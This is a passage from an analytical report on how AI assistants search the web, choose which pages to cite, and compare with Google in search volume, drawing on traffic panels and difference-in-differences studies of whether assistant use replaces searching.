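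When an assistant keeps searching, its queries get narrower. 5.4 Thinking made more than one search call in 71% of runs. It did so in 11% of runs on simple factual questions and 88% of runs on questions that required combining information. Of its 4,077 queries after the first call, 13 repeated an earlier one. The share of queries with an exact phrase in quotation marks rose from 1.0% in the first call to 22.7% in later ones, and the share with the "site:" operator, which limits a search to one website, rose from 25.1% to 54.7%.

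When a model writes a "site:" query, it picks the website before it sees any results, much like a person who goes straight to Wikipedia. This could benefit well-known sites at the expense of obscure ones, whatever is on their pages. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the narrower queries found better pages.

### Who supplies the index

An assistant can search only the pages in an index, and a large index takes years to build. Google and Microsoft each already had one. Microsoft's Copilot uses Bing, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode use the same index as ordinary Google Search. Google's AI features can link to a page only if it is eligible to appear in ordinary Search with a text preview.

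Anthropic licenses at least part of what Claude searches. When Claude's web search came out in March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic had added Brave Search, a smaller search engine with its own index, to its public list of companies that process its customers' data. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic Trust Center*, reports that when asked to look up pelican facts, Claude searched for "Interesting pelican facts" and got the same ten results as Brave gave for that query. A copy of the list from June 2026, in StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors*, still includes Brave. It also includes TurboPuffer, a search database company, for web search, so Anthropic may now store and search some pages itself.

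ChatGPT's sources of search results are less certain. According to the trade publication Search Engine Land, OpenAI's public position in 2025 was that ChatGPT relied on its own crawler, Bing and licensed data from publishers. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Using SerpApi To Scrape Google Search Results* (2025) describes an August report by the news site The Information that OpenAI was also getting some Google results from SerpApi, a company that copies them automatically, and using them for current events such as news and sports.

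Rudzki's *ChatGPT built its own search index* gives the most detailed account. Between May 21 and July 21, 2026, the data stream from ChatGPT's servers labeled each search result with one of four sources. Rudzki identifies "Labrador" as OpenAI's own index, with separate sections for news, Wikipedia, scientific papers, shopping and other content. The other three labels appear to belong to services that copy results from Google. Rudzki works for Peec AI, which sells tools for monitoring how brands appear in assistants' answers and so benefits if ChatGPT looks like a separate system that needs its own monitoring. But the labels are fairly direct evidence, and a colleague of Rudzki's found support for the Google connection by choosing a website that got no visitors from search and asking only ChatGPT about it. Google's statistics for the site showed a spike on those days.

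Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in the Google antitrust case that OpenAI began building its own search index in 2023 and hoped to answer 80% of queries from it by the end of that year (cited in Rudzki). He also said that even with access to Google's data, OpenAI would need at least five years to find out whether it could answer every query from its own index. Microsoft remains a search supplier for ChatGPT. At its developer conference in June 2026, it announced Web IQ, a search service for AI systems that runs on Bing's index. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* lists ChatGPT among the products that already use the same infrastructure.

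OpenAI also stores copies of pages. Another of Rudzki's colleagues put up a test website with a billion pages, and by early September 2026 OpenAI's crawler had fetched 6 million of them. ChatGPT could also return homepages even in a mode that stops it from opening live pages. A site's server may therefore record no request when ChatGPT uses one of its pages.

Jiang and colleagues found that most of the pages ChatGPT cited were missing from Google's top results, even though many Google results seem to reach ChatGPT. For each question, they collected the first five pages of Google results, about 43 links. Those links included only 9.4% of the pages that 5.3 Instant cited and 6.4% of those that 5.5 Instant cited. When they matched whole websites instead of exact pages, the shares rose to 26.1% and 22.8%.

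This comparison is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT uses Google. The researchers searched Google with the original question, while ChatGPT had searched with its own rewritten versions. They also counted every page that ChatGPT cited in any of twenty runs, and more than 40% of the pages it retrieved for a given question turned up in only one run. Even the search tool that OpenAI sells to developers, also run twenty times per question, found less than a quarter of the cited pages. The comparison does show that a high position on Google is a poor guide to whether ChatGPT will cite a page.

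The choice of index affects which sites an assistant can use. In the donated conversations, Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in ChatGPT and Grok and ranked high in DeepSeek, but Amani and colleagues found neither in Claude's results. DeepSeek, unlike the others, often retrieved pages from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. Claude's results leaned towards programming sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. Some of this pattern probably reflects what people use Claude for, but the assistants also retrieved different mixes of sites when given the same 1,000 prompts.

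Results were also fairly concentrated. Ten websites supplied 21% of what ChatGPT retrieved in the donated conversations and 32% of what Grok retrieved. Wikipedia was among the most frequent sources for all four assistants.

### From retrieved page to citation

Most of the pages an assistant retrieves stay out of view unless the person looks for them, and often even then, whereas a person who searches on Google can see the links they don't open. The donated conversations include both the pages that a search returned and the links in the reply.

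| Assistant | Pages retrieved per reply | Links cited per reply | Share of retrieved pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28.4 | 4.0 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% |

These averages cover replies for which the assistant searched the web. ChatGPT's histories include the actual queries for only some of those replies, and in that group ChatGPT retrieved about 43 pages per reply.

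Retrieving more pages does not bring many more citations. In Jiang and colleagues' recordings, 5.4 Thinking retrieved almost four times as many pages as 5.3 Instant but cited only about 40% more. The share of retrieved pages that ChatGPT cites has fallen with newer models, from 17.5% for GPT-4o to 14.7% for GPT-5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.2. The number of links in a reply has stayed fairly steady, so a page's chance of being linked depends a lot on how many other pages the search retrieves.

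Grok's very low share may come from the app more than from the model. Through the developer interface, Grok-4.3 cited 25.5% of the pages it retrieved. The donated conversations used older versions of Grok, so the model could account for some of the gap, but a company can also choose to display fewer links.

Jiang and colleagues looked for features that distinguished cited pages from uncited ones. The best predictor, though a modest one, was how often a page came up in other runs of the same question. Given one cited and one uncited page, picking the more frequent one would identify the cited one about 62% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The length of the extract that came with a page also helped a little. About 17% of cited pages had an extract of at least 500 characters, compared with under 2% of uncited ones. A longer extract may give the model enough to support a statement,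 though certain kinds of site may just produce longer extracts. A page's position in the results mattered less than on an ordinary results page, and ChatGPT still cited around a fifth of the pages below fifteenth place.

These figures slightly overstate what people see. ChatGPT sometimes attaches supporting pages to a source it cites, and Jiang and colleagues counted those pages as cited even when the reply did not display them separately.

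Amani and colleagues found that assistants were more likely to cite popular websites, on top of any advantage those sites already had in being retrieved. They describe these sites as more authoritative, but they measured authority with Tranco, which ranks websites by popularity.

About 5% of ChatGPT's links led to pages that none of its searches had returned, and most of those pages were on Wikipedia. The model presumably produced the addresses from memory, which is easy with Wikipedia because its addresses follow its article titles. Made-up links were rare. About 1% of the links from memory and 2% of those from search results pointed to a page that did not exist and that the Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, had never saved.

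The opposite case, where an assistant uses a page but doesn't cite it, is probably worse for the site. To estimate how common this is, Amani and colleagues broke replies into single factual claims and checked each one against the text of the pages. The citation right after a claim supported it 30% to 46% of the time, and other citations in the same reply supported some of the remaining claims. But for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages the assistant retrieved but didn't cite. The high end of that range is unsurprising for an assistant like Grok, which showed less than one link per reply.

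A page can support a claim that the model didn't take from it. A model might have been able to give 1721 as the date of the Treaty of Nystad before it retrieved five pages with the same date, and it would be odd to expect it to cite all five. Some of these claims will be similar common knowledge. For less familiar facts, the uncited page is more likely to be the source, and its publisher cannot know that the page contributed to the answer.

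Another 15% to 20% or more of the claims had no support in any page, cited or not. These were also the least reliable. On ChatGPT they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims followed directly by a supporting citation and 3.33 for claims supported only by uncited pages. A reply with a few links can therefore mix claims drawn from retrieved pages with less reliable claims drawn from the model's training.

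### How far "query reformulator" fits

In the donated ChatGPT histories, about 61 of every 1,000 messages people sent led to a search. Those searches returned around 1,730 pages, and the replies contained about 244 links. These counts don't cover how many of the links people opened.

For the 61 messages that led to a search, "query reformulator" is an accurate but incomplete description of the assistant. Assistants rewrite nearly every question they search for, often using words from earlier in the conversation and sometimes switching to another language. A pure query reformulator would leave the rest to the search engine and the person, as Google's Web Guide nearly does. ChatGPT and its competitors also read the results, write the answer and choose which sources to name. Each of those steps can prevent a website visit that good rewriting had made possible.

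The label doesn't describe the other 939 messages. Many of them would not have sent anyone to a website anyway. Where a message did ask for information, the model's decision not to search affected knowledge sites more than any choice of wording could have, because it excluded all of them. That decision also varies widely between models. The same 1,000 prompts led to anywhere from 140 to 825 searches, so a company could greatly change how often its assistant consults the web just by releasing a new model.

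With the basic version of Anthropic's search tool, every result goes into the text that Claude works from. In newer versions, Claude can write and run a short program that first filters the results and keeps only what looks relevant. This reduces the amount of text the model processes, and it means the model may never read some of the pages a search returns.

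## Which questions people take to an assistant and which to a search engine

Routing is a person's choice to take a question to a search engine, an assistant, both, or directly to a website. Records of routing show where people took their questions but not where they would have taken them without ChatGPT, so they don't establish whether ChatGPT drew questions away from Google or Wikipedia.

It is hard to compare how much people use assistants and search engines because Google counts searches, ChatGPT receives messages, and the companies that monitor web use have their own units. Published figures for searching on assistants range from about 4% to 20% of searching on Google, and much of that spread comes from different definitions of a search.

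### Finding, learning and doing

In 2002 the computer scientist Andrei Broder divided web searches into three kinds, and search companies still use versions of his scheme. In a navigational search, the person wants a particular site and types "facebook" or the name of their bank. In an informational search, they want to learn something and don't much mind which page it comes from. In a transactional search, they want to do something, such as buy shoes or download a program.

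Assistants have little to offer someone who only wants to reach their bank's website. Some navigational searches lead to an assistant. ChatGPT was the fifth most common site for Americans to visit right after a desktop search in early 2025, and the ninth a year later, according to the marketing trade publication PPC Land. Many of these visitors had presumably typed "chatgpt" into Google, so their search counts towards Google's total and their later questions count towards ChatGPT's.

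*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes searches that an answer can satisfy from those that only a website can, a distinction that cuts across Broder's categories. Informational searches like the treaty question seem suited to an assistant, but someone who wants to watch a guitar lesson or read car owners arguing about a gearbox is also trying to learn something, and needs the video or the discussion itself. Some transactional searches no longer need a website. A person who looks for a translation tool wants a sentence translated, and an assistant can translate it.

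Web search has also let assistants take on questions about current prices or yesterday's news, which people once had to take elsewhere.

The sites people open after a search give a rough idea of how much search traffic assistants are unlikely to replace. In the United States in early 2026, the top five were YouTube, Reddit, Amazon, Facebook and Wikipedia. An assistant can answer many of the questions people take to Wikipedia and some of those they take to Reddit. It can also recommend a kettle, but most people who search for one and open Amazon probably want to buy it there.

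### OpenAI's one-fifth

At a dinner OpenAI hosted in New York on November 2, 2026, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that ChatGPT's volume of "search-like queries" was roughly one-fifth of Google's.

Fry defined a search in two ways. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a narrow definition, under which a search happens every time someone asks a question and ChatGPT goes to the web. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a broad one, under which a search is "basically anything" that a person would traditionally have taken to a search engine. If ChatGPT answers a question about a treaty from memory, that is a search only under the broad definition. A request for a poem about last night's football match is probably a search only under the narrow definition, because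 ChatGPT would look up the score, but hardly anyone would have asked Google for the poem.

The news site The Verge reported the narrow version. As Shi and colleagues summarize its account, OpenAI leaves out requests that ChatGPT answers without searching the web, such as defining a term. Neither version came with a source for the Google figure, and Fry didn't say what period or countries the comparison covered. Fry also mentioned growth from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months, which refers to weekly users, not searches.

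Shi and colleagues note that in August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as one of the biggest search engines under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on large online platforms.

### How much of ChatGPT's use is looking things up

Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and Harvard analyzed 1.5 million conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Stox uses two of their results to compare ChatGPT with Google in *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google’s Search Volume*. About 24% of use was for seeking information, such as facts, products or recipes. The researchers also sorted use by what the person wanted from ChatGPT, and 51.6% was "asking", meaning seeking information or advice to make a better judgment. Most of the rest was having ChatGPT carry out a task. The two percentages overlap because a factual question usually also counts as asking.

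Stox, a search consultant writing for the marketing software company Ahrefs, thinks both figures are too low. People also use Google to translate and calculate, and programmers have long searched for help with their code, but the study put these uses in other categories. Stox looked at the study's examples and classified 65% of ChatGPT use as things people traditionally searched for on Google, though this estimate is one person's informed judgment.

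Google announced in January 2025 that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025.

| What counts as a search on ChatGPT | Share of use | Number per day | Compared with Google's searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking facts, products or recipes | 24% | 0.6 billion | 4.4% |
| All asking | 51.6% | 1.29 billion | 9.4% |
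| Anything people traditionally searched for (Stox's estimate) | 65% | 1.63 billion | 11.9% |
| Every message | 100% | 2.5 billion | 18% |

Another marketing company, seoClarity, estimated 7.5%. All of these estimates are lower than Fry's, but Fry spoke more than a year after the ChatGPT data in the table, and ChatGPT had grown by then.

The narrow definition is still hard to reconcile with the figures. A fifth of 13.7 billion is about 2.7 billion searches a day. If ChatGPT's messages had doubled since July 2025, to 5 billion a day, about 55% of them would have to trigger a web search to reach that number. The share was 6.1% in the chat histories that Amani and colleagues collected, and it has probably not risen ninefold since. MediaPost reports that the marketing data company Semrush found that the number of ChatGPT sessions with search enabled, and their share of all sessions, fell every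 month from November 2025 to February 2026.

OpenAI may be counting the queries ChatGPT sends rather than users' messages. In the donated histories, ChatGPT averaged 3.1 queries per prompt when it searched, so searching on about 18% of 5 billion daily messages would be enough to reach a fifth of Google's searches. Or Fry may have been using the broad definition. If asking still made up 51.6% of messages, that would be 2.6 billion a day, also close to a fifth. Both calculations rely on a guess about how much ChatGPT has grown and a Google figure that is nearly two years old.

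### What panels of computers record

For its *New Research*, the audience research company SparkToro counted searches on 41 websites, including shops and social networks. It used data from Datos, a company owned by Semrush that records which web addresses people open on their computers. The Datos panel includes millions of devices in the United States and Europe.

In the last quarter of 2025, Google handled 73.7% of those searches in the United States and AI tools handled 3.2%, or one AI session for every 23 Google searches. Amazon, Bing and YouTube each had more searches than ChatGPT. Google's share was about five points higher in the European Union and the United Kingdom than in the United States, and ChatGPT's was slightly higher.

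These figures are hard to reconcile with one-fifth. SparkToro's definition of a search on an assistant is broader than Fry's because it includes requests for code, images and essays, but it is also stricter because it counts a whole conversation as one search, however many messages it contains. The panel also covers only desktop browsers. Rand Fishkin, SparkToro's co-founder, estimates that two-thirds of searches happen on mobile devices, and 250 million people a week talk to ChatGPT by voice, many of them probably on a phone. Growth during 2026 might account for some of the remaining gap.

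AI tools' share of all desktop activity in the American panel rose from 0.41% in January 2025 to 0.93% in March 2026, according to PPC Land. Search engines accounted for roughly 10% at the end of 2025, PPC Land (2026) reported in an earlier article.

Assistants look much bigger when measured by reach, the share of people who use a tool at all. These are the Datos figures for March 2026.

| Tool | Share of desktop users, United States | Share of desktop users, EU and UK |
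|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 34.8% | 44.8% |
| Gemini | 16.1% | 18.9% |
| Claude | 8.5% | 9.6% |

Europeans were more likely than Americans to use all three. But by the second quarter of 2026, ChatGPT's share in Europe had fallen by at least four percentage points, according to Search Engine Journal. Visitor numbers are a poor guide to how many questions people ask. SparkToro found that only about half of ChatGPT's monthly desktop visitors typed a prompt. The head of Datos suggested that many of the others had opened a conversation someone else had shared with them.

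ChatGPT use is much lower in the measurement company Comscore's panel than in Datos's. Using Comscore records, Shi and colleagues found that ChatGPT reached 4.6% of active American desktop households in October 2024 and at most about 7.9% in any month up to July 2025. Datos reported 25% of American desktop users in January 2025. The Comscore panel probably includes many computers that people seldom use, because only about 49% of its households made a Google search in a given month, while SparkToro found that 95% of Americans use traditional search engines each month, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Sparktoro Research* (2025). In both panels, far more people use search engines than ChatGPT, but neither is reliable for the exact percentage.

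### What people still ask Google

Panel data show that a growing share of web searches are informational, the opposite of what one might expect if people were taking their questions to ChatGPT and keeping Google for finding websites. Search Engine Journal reports from Datos' *State of Search Q2 2026* that informational searches rose from 59.7% to 65.1% of American desktop searches in a year, and from 55.4% to 61.3% in Europe. Navigational searches on Google in the United States fell from 22.9% to 16.4%.

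The share of informational searches would have risen just as much if their number had stayed the same and Americans had made about 8% fewer searches overall. That seems unlikely, because Google's total appears to be growing. Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years. His statement covers more than American desktops, though, and he gave no figure.

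People phrase their questions differently on an assistant than on a search engine. Semrush compared ChatGPT prompts with its database of 27 billion search keywords and found that most didn't resemble them. In its example, a person who might type "best project management software" into Google tells ChatGPT that they manage a remote engineering team of 12 and describes the team's problems. The person wants software either way, so unfamiliar wording doesn't prove that the question is new. But the longer version also asks for advice about that particular team, which probably no web page has been written to give. Requests like this may be part of the reason that asking makes up twice as much of ChatGPT's use as looking for facts.

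Messages to assistants differ from search queries most clearly in length. Only 1.7% of American desktop searches in March 2026 had 15 or more words, while in Amani and colleagues' data, most of the messages that led assistants to search had more than 20. Many of the extra words probably describe the person's circumstances.

The interface seems to affect how people write their questions. Queries in Google's AI Mode are three times as long as ordinary ones, and nearly one in six uses voice or an image, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. People may write long questions to ChatGPT partly because its interface encourages it, as well as because they save their complicated questions for it.

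According to Fry, ChatGPT searches the web for topics including people, places and things about which the user needs current information, as well as finance and health, where OpenAI wants answers to be factual and up to date. People may also ask it many questions that it answers without searching, such as questions about old treaties.

### Moving between the two

Traffic records give little evidence of why someone chose one tool over the other. Datos has no data on what ChatGPT's visitors intended, and Shi and colleagues had no access to the text of prompts. A person might take a question about a treaty to ChatGPT because they expect a clear answer, or because it is already open in a tab.

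Many people use both assistants and search engines. In early 2026, Google and YouTube were the sites people most often visited after an AI tool, in both the United States and Europe. Some people were probably checking what the assistant had told them, but others may have moved on to a new question, and Google and YouTube are so popular that they would rank high after almost any activity.

Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, Wikipedia rose from seventh to third among the sites Europeans visited from a search. Search Engine Journal suggests that people may be using it to check information from less reliable sources, but notes that Wikipedia may simply rank better in search results.

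To identify when people use a search engine to check an assistant's answer, a researcher would need each person's prompt and their next few searches. Someone who asked ChatGPT which treaty ended the Great Northern War and then searched Google for "Treaty of Nystad" might be checking the answer or might want to read more. The wording of the search could sometimes help, since "Treaty of Nystad 1721 correct" suggests checking and "Treaty of Nystad map" suggests further reading.

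### Three awkward cases

Each counting method gives odd results in some common situations. The table shows how four of these methods count an email draft, a follow-up question and an AI Overview.

| What the person does | OpenAI's narrow definition | Stox's count of every message | SparkToro | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has ChatGPT draft an email | 0, or 1 if it searches the web | 1 | 1 | 1 |
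| Asks ChatGPT the treaty question, then "did they ever get it back?" | 0, 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks Google both questions separately | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reads an AI Overview about the treaty on Google | 1, for Google | 1, for Google | 1, for Google | 1, for Google |

Counting all use of chat assistants overstates how often people use them for search, because it includes tasks such as drafting an email. If asking made up the same share of sessions as of messages, counting only those sessions would cut the AI tools' share in SparkToro's study from 3.2% to about 1.7%. But drafting an email can also involve a search. When someone wants to complain to an airline about a canceled flight, ChatGPT might look up the compensation rules before writing the letter. The person might well have searched for those rules otherwise, so leaving out every email would undercount searches.

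Follow-ups have the opposite effect in SparkToro's count. On Google, the question about Sweden getting its land back would count as a second search, but on ChatGPT it counts as part of the first session. Shi and colleagues likewise treat a conversation as one session unless more than an hour passes between page loads. Counting messages includes each follow-up separately, but it also gives "make it shorter" and "thanks" the same weight as a question about a treaty.

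Google's query total may have the same weakness. Alphabet says a significant portion of AI Mode queries lead to a follow-up question. If Google counts those follow-ups in its reported query growth, some of that growth comes from longer conversations rather than from people asking about more topics.

AI Overviews complicate the comparison most, because every measure in the table counts the question as a web search even when a language model wrote the answer. SparkToro reports that about 16% of Google results pages showed an Overview. Applied to Google's 73.7% share, that is nearly 12% of American desktop searches in the study, compared with 3.2% for all the AI tools together. SparkToro concludes that Google is the largest AI search tool by at least an order of magnitude, but its American figures put the ratio at a little under four, even assuming that everyone who was shown an Overview read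 it.

AI Mode was much smaller, at 0.13% of American desktop visits and 0.29% of European ones in the second quarter of 2026. But it is now harder to count separately from AI Overviews. In Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Pichai said the company had recently combined the two into a single search experience. A person can now type the treaty question into Google, read a generated answer and ask whether Sweden ever got its land back, much as they would on ChatGPT.

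## Whether using an assistant replaces searching

Assistants can reduce or increase searches, just as they can visits. Someone who asks ChatGPT which treaty ended the Great Northern War may skip a Google search for it (substitution), but the answer may lead them to search for a map of Livonia that they wouldn't otherwise have looked for (complementarity). The same person can do both, so the net effect on their searches depends on which effect is larger over a longer period.

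Measuring either effect means comparing what people did with what they would have done without the assistant, which nobody can observe. Counting a person's searches before and after they start using ChatGPT is a poor guide, because other things in their life change too. Their searches may fall because the summer holidays have begun, or rise because they have a new job and more to look up, even while ChatGPT replaces some of their searches.

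### Estimating the searches that never happened

Researchers usually estimate how many searches a person would have made without an assistant by looking at people who have not yet started using one, a method called difference-in-differences. Imagine that Anna starts using ChatGPT in March and Ben starts in September. Between February and June, Anna's weekly searches fall from 30 to 24 and Ben's fall from 25 to 23. Anna's searches fell by 6 a week, but Ben's fell by 2 without ChatGPT, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT is a fall of 4 searches a week.

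The method assumes that Anna's searches would also have fallen by 2 without ChatGPT, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. This can hold even though Anna searched more than Ben to begin with. If Anna had exams in February and none in June, the assumption is false, and the estimate wrongly includes the effect of her exams ending. The method also assumes that Anna did not change her searching in February because she was about to start using ChatGPT. That is probably safe, since few people plan this weeks ahead.

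Three research teams have applied this method to records from Comscore's American panel. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, 2025) followed 2,041 households that started using ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google's Bard in or after December 2022. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (*Beyond Search*, 2026) followed 4,394 people who started using an assistant between August 2023 and January 2024. Shi and colleagues followed 1,008 households that started using ChatGPT between late October 2024 and July 2025. All three teams dated adoption from the first of three consecutive weeks of use, which excludes anyone who tried an assistant only once.

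Padilla et al. and Shi et al. compared households that adopted an assistant only with households that adopted one later. Households that never adopted one would have been a poor comparison. Before they started using an assistant, adopters in the earlier study averaged 32.7 searches per week, compared with 7.9 across the wider panel.

Gholami and colleagues used an older version of the method, which can also use people who have already adopted ChatGPT as a comparison group. In the example, Anna's autumn searches would then help estimate how much Ben would have searched without ChatGPT. If Anna's searches were still falling then because of ChatGPT, the estimate would understate how much it reduced Ben's.

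### Searches rise first and fall later

The table shows how the number of searches per week changed, compared with the week before adoption.

| | Padilla and colleagues | Gholami and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks | +18.4 (weeks 0–2) | Rise | +8.8 (weeks 0–3) |
| Up to week 19 | −0.3 (weeks 3–19) | Gradual decline, very uncertain by weeks 8–12 | −5.7 (weeks 4–19) |
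| From week 20 | −7.1, or 21.7% (weeks 20–47) | Not followed | −13.8, or about 39% (weeks 20–30) |

All three studies found that people searched more when they took up an assistant. Part of this rise comes from how adoption is defined. Adopters had to use an assistant three weeks in a row, so they were at their computers in each of those weeks, and people at their computers also search. Padilla and colleagues adjusted for this using visits to email, shopping and news sites, but those visits rose only slightly, so the adjustment may have missed some of the extra activity.

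The later falls are large but imprecise. Allowing for the margin of error, the 21.7% fall could be anywhere from under 1% to about 43%, and the 39% fall anywhere from about 13% to 65%. The two estimates are therefore compatible, and they don't establish that substitution grew stronger between 2023 and 2025. One might expect it to have grown, because in 2023 most people's assistants could not search the web and gave no links, so they were little use for anything recent.

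*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a paper about Google and Reddit, treats Padilla and colleagues' result as evidence of substitution and Gholami and colleagues' as evidence of complementarity. The two studies may disagree about searching mostly because they followed people for different lengths of time. Gholami and colleagues stopped at 12 weeks after adoption, and the clear fall in searches that Padilla and colleagues found began at around week 20. If Padilla and colleagues had also stopped at 12 weeks, they would have reported a rise in searches followed by no detectable change.

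Timing explains less about the websites people visited. Gholami and colleagues found that adopters visited more different sites each week, and that this increase shrank over the 12 weeks but did not disappear. Padilla and colleagues found that after week 20, traffic to sites outside the 500 most popular had fallen by 26%, with no detectable change for the top 500. Both findings could be true of the same people, because the first study counted different sites and the second counted browser requests, and someone can visit more sites while loading fewer pages on each. The 26% fall is also uncertain enough that chance could explain it.

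Gholami and colleagues also recorded the browsing of 308 Americans through a browser extension, beginning in May 2025. Among the 187 who used assistants, only about 8% of browsing sessions included a visit to one. Most sessions included a search engine. A session was a period of browsing without a break of more than 30 minutes. A typical session with a search engine lasted nearly two hours, so the 8% isn't the share of questions that people took to an assistant.

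When people used an assistant and a search engine in the same session, they visited 20.8 sites on average, compared with 17.1 when they used only a search engine. The gap shrinks to about two sites after controlling for the person and the length of the session. Someone planning a long trip, for example, will probably use both tools and open many sites anyway. In sessions with both tools, when people switched from one to the other and didn't go back, 60% of the switches were from the search engine to the assistant.

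### What people stopped searching for

In Padilla and colleagues' data, searches containing a question word such as "how" or "who" fell by about a third after week 20. Searches consisting only of a site's name, such as "reddit", showed no statistically significant change. We would expect this pattern if people were replacing some searches with an assistant, because an assistant without links could answer questions but could not take people to a site.

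The contrast is weaker than it looks, because both kinds of search may have fallen by the same proportion. Site-name searches also fell by an estimated 30% or so, but people made so few of them (about 0.8 a week) that the researchers could not distinguish the fall from zero.

The results also differed by when households adopted. Among households that adopted in the spring of 2023, around the time Microsoft opened Bing Chat to everyone, total searches fell by 18.8 a week while Google searches stayed level. The fall must have been almost entirely on other search engines, probably Bing. Some of the apparent move away from searching may therefore have been a move from Bing's results page to the chat page next to it. Households that adopted shortly before this group showed no change in total searches.

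Among the knowledge sites Padilla and colleagues examined, traffic fell most clearly at Stack Overflow, by about 69%, but only 287 households visited it often enough to count, and the result is only marginally significant. They found no significant change for Wikipedia or Reddit, though the margin of error for Wikipedia is so wide that traffic could have fallen by most of its earlier level or risen by more than half. Traffic to education sites apparently fell by 89%, which is hard to believe when people were still making about four-fifths of their earlier searches. A few very heavy users probably influenced that average.

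### Why people start when they do

People choose when to take up an assistant, and their reason for doing so may also affect how much they search. A student who begins a thesis in January might start using ChatGPT, search Google more, and hand the thesis in that June. Their searches would rise and then fall, much as in the table, even if ChatGPT replaced none of them. The searches could even end up below their starting level if the thesis had already increased them in the week before the student took up ChatGPT, because the researchers compared every later week with that one.

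Padilla and colleagues argue that a hidden cause of this kind is unlikely, because it would have to leave searching unchanged for about five months and then suddenly reduce it. But in their estimates, weekly searches rose by 18, returned to their earlier level and then fell below it. A busy period that gradually ended could produce that pattern.

Their other checks help more, but none solves the problem. The results stayed similar when they used a baseline week as early as five weeks before adoption, which makes it less likely that one unusual week created the fall. They also gave households random adoption dates and found an average effect near zero, which argues against a general decline in searching. But random dates wouldn't line up with an event such as a thesis, so this test can't detect that kind of cause.

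Some of the fall in searching probably comes from people using assistants instead. Two studies found that searching rose and then fell, in different years and with different versions of the assistants, and people who got answers from ChatGPT every week presumably skipped some searches as a result. It is uncertain how much of the 22% or 39% fall this explains. Adopters were unusually heavy searchers, so neither figure should be applied to the whole population. Both studies cover only desktop computers, so a person who switched to searching on their phone would appear to have stopped searching.

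### A date that OpenAI chose

OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to paying subscribers in October 2024, to free users with an account that December, and to people without an account on February 5, 2025. Households already using ChatGPT without an account could not choose the last date, so it is unlikely that many of them happened to start a new job or a thesis at that time.

Shi and colleagues compared 945 such households with 429 that had used Gemini but not ChatGPT. Over the following 25 weeks, the first group's ChatGPT use rose slightly, but its searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo showed no detectable overall change. The estimate was almost exactly zero, plus or minus about 3.7 searches a week. Gemini users may have been replacing searches with Gemini during the same months. If so, the comparison measures only any further reduction from ChatGPT's new feature, not the fall in searching that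 both groups shared.

The average seems to hide a difference between households. Among those that had made no more than about 18.5 searches a week, searches fell by 3.7 a week, or 35.8%. Among heavier searchers, the estimate was a rise of 2.9 a week, which could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT use rose by about the same amount in both groups.

Lighter and heavier searchers may have wanted different things from a search engine. Before the change, lighter searchers' clicks went more often to online tools and companies' own product sites, while heavier searchers' clicks went more often to social media and adult sites. ChatGPT can solve an equation that someone would have taken to Microsoft Math Solver, and with web search it can answer a question about the latest iPhone, but it can't replace a YouTube video or a Reddit discussion.

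This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With one statistical method, clicks from search engines to online tools fell by 46% after the change, and clicks to product sites fell by 27%. With another, both fell by about 10%, and neither fall was distinguishable from zero. For reference sites, which include encyclopedias, the estimates were a 39.5% fall and a 1.5% rise. The two groups' clicks to reference sites were also already diverging before February, so the comparison provides little evidence about Wikipedia.

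Another problem with the 35.8% figure is that lighter searchers' recorded ChatGPT use rose by only 0.11 sessions a week, while their searches fell by 3.7 a week. To account for the whole fall, each extra session would have had to replace about 34 searches. ChatGPT's web search may explain part of this by making the conversations people already had with it better substitutes for Google. The true rise in use was probably also larger, because Shi and colleagues identified sessions mainly from records that ChatGPT rarely creates for people without an account. But with use measured this badly, it is hard to be sure that ChatGPT caused the fall in searches.

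A second statistical method gave a smaller drop for lighter searchers, of 2.8 searches a week. Shi and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they chose the method and how to divide lighter from heavier searchers after comparing alternatives.

They also looked at whether searches fell sooner among households that adopted ChatGPT after February 5, when everyone had access to its web search. In weeks 4 to 19 after adoption, searches had fallen by 14.8 a week in these households and by only 0.5 in households that adopted earlier. But they could follow only 54 of the later adopters as far as week 19. When they included only households they could follow that long, the difference between the groups over the first 20 weeks shrank from 12.8 searches a week to 7.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

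Searching fell after February 5 among lighter searchers, whereas the people who adopted assistants in 2023 and then cut back were heavy searchers. The two comparisons measure the effects of different changes. Adopting an assistant gives a person everything it can do, including explaining a treaty from memory, while the February change only added web search for people who already had the rest. Heavy searchers who used ChatGPT may have already moved suitable questions to it months earlier.

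### How often ChatGPT sends people to a site

A site that loses a visitor from search can still get one from the assistant. Shi and colleagues measured referral incidence, the share of searches or assistant sessions that lead to at least one visit to an outside site. It was 31.1% for Google searches and 5.4% for ChatGPT sessions.

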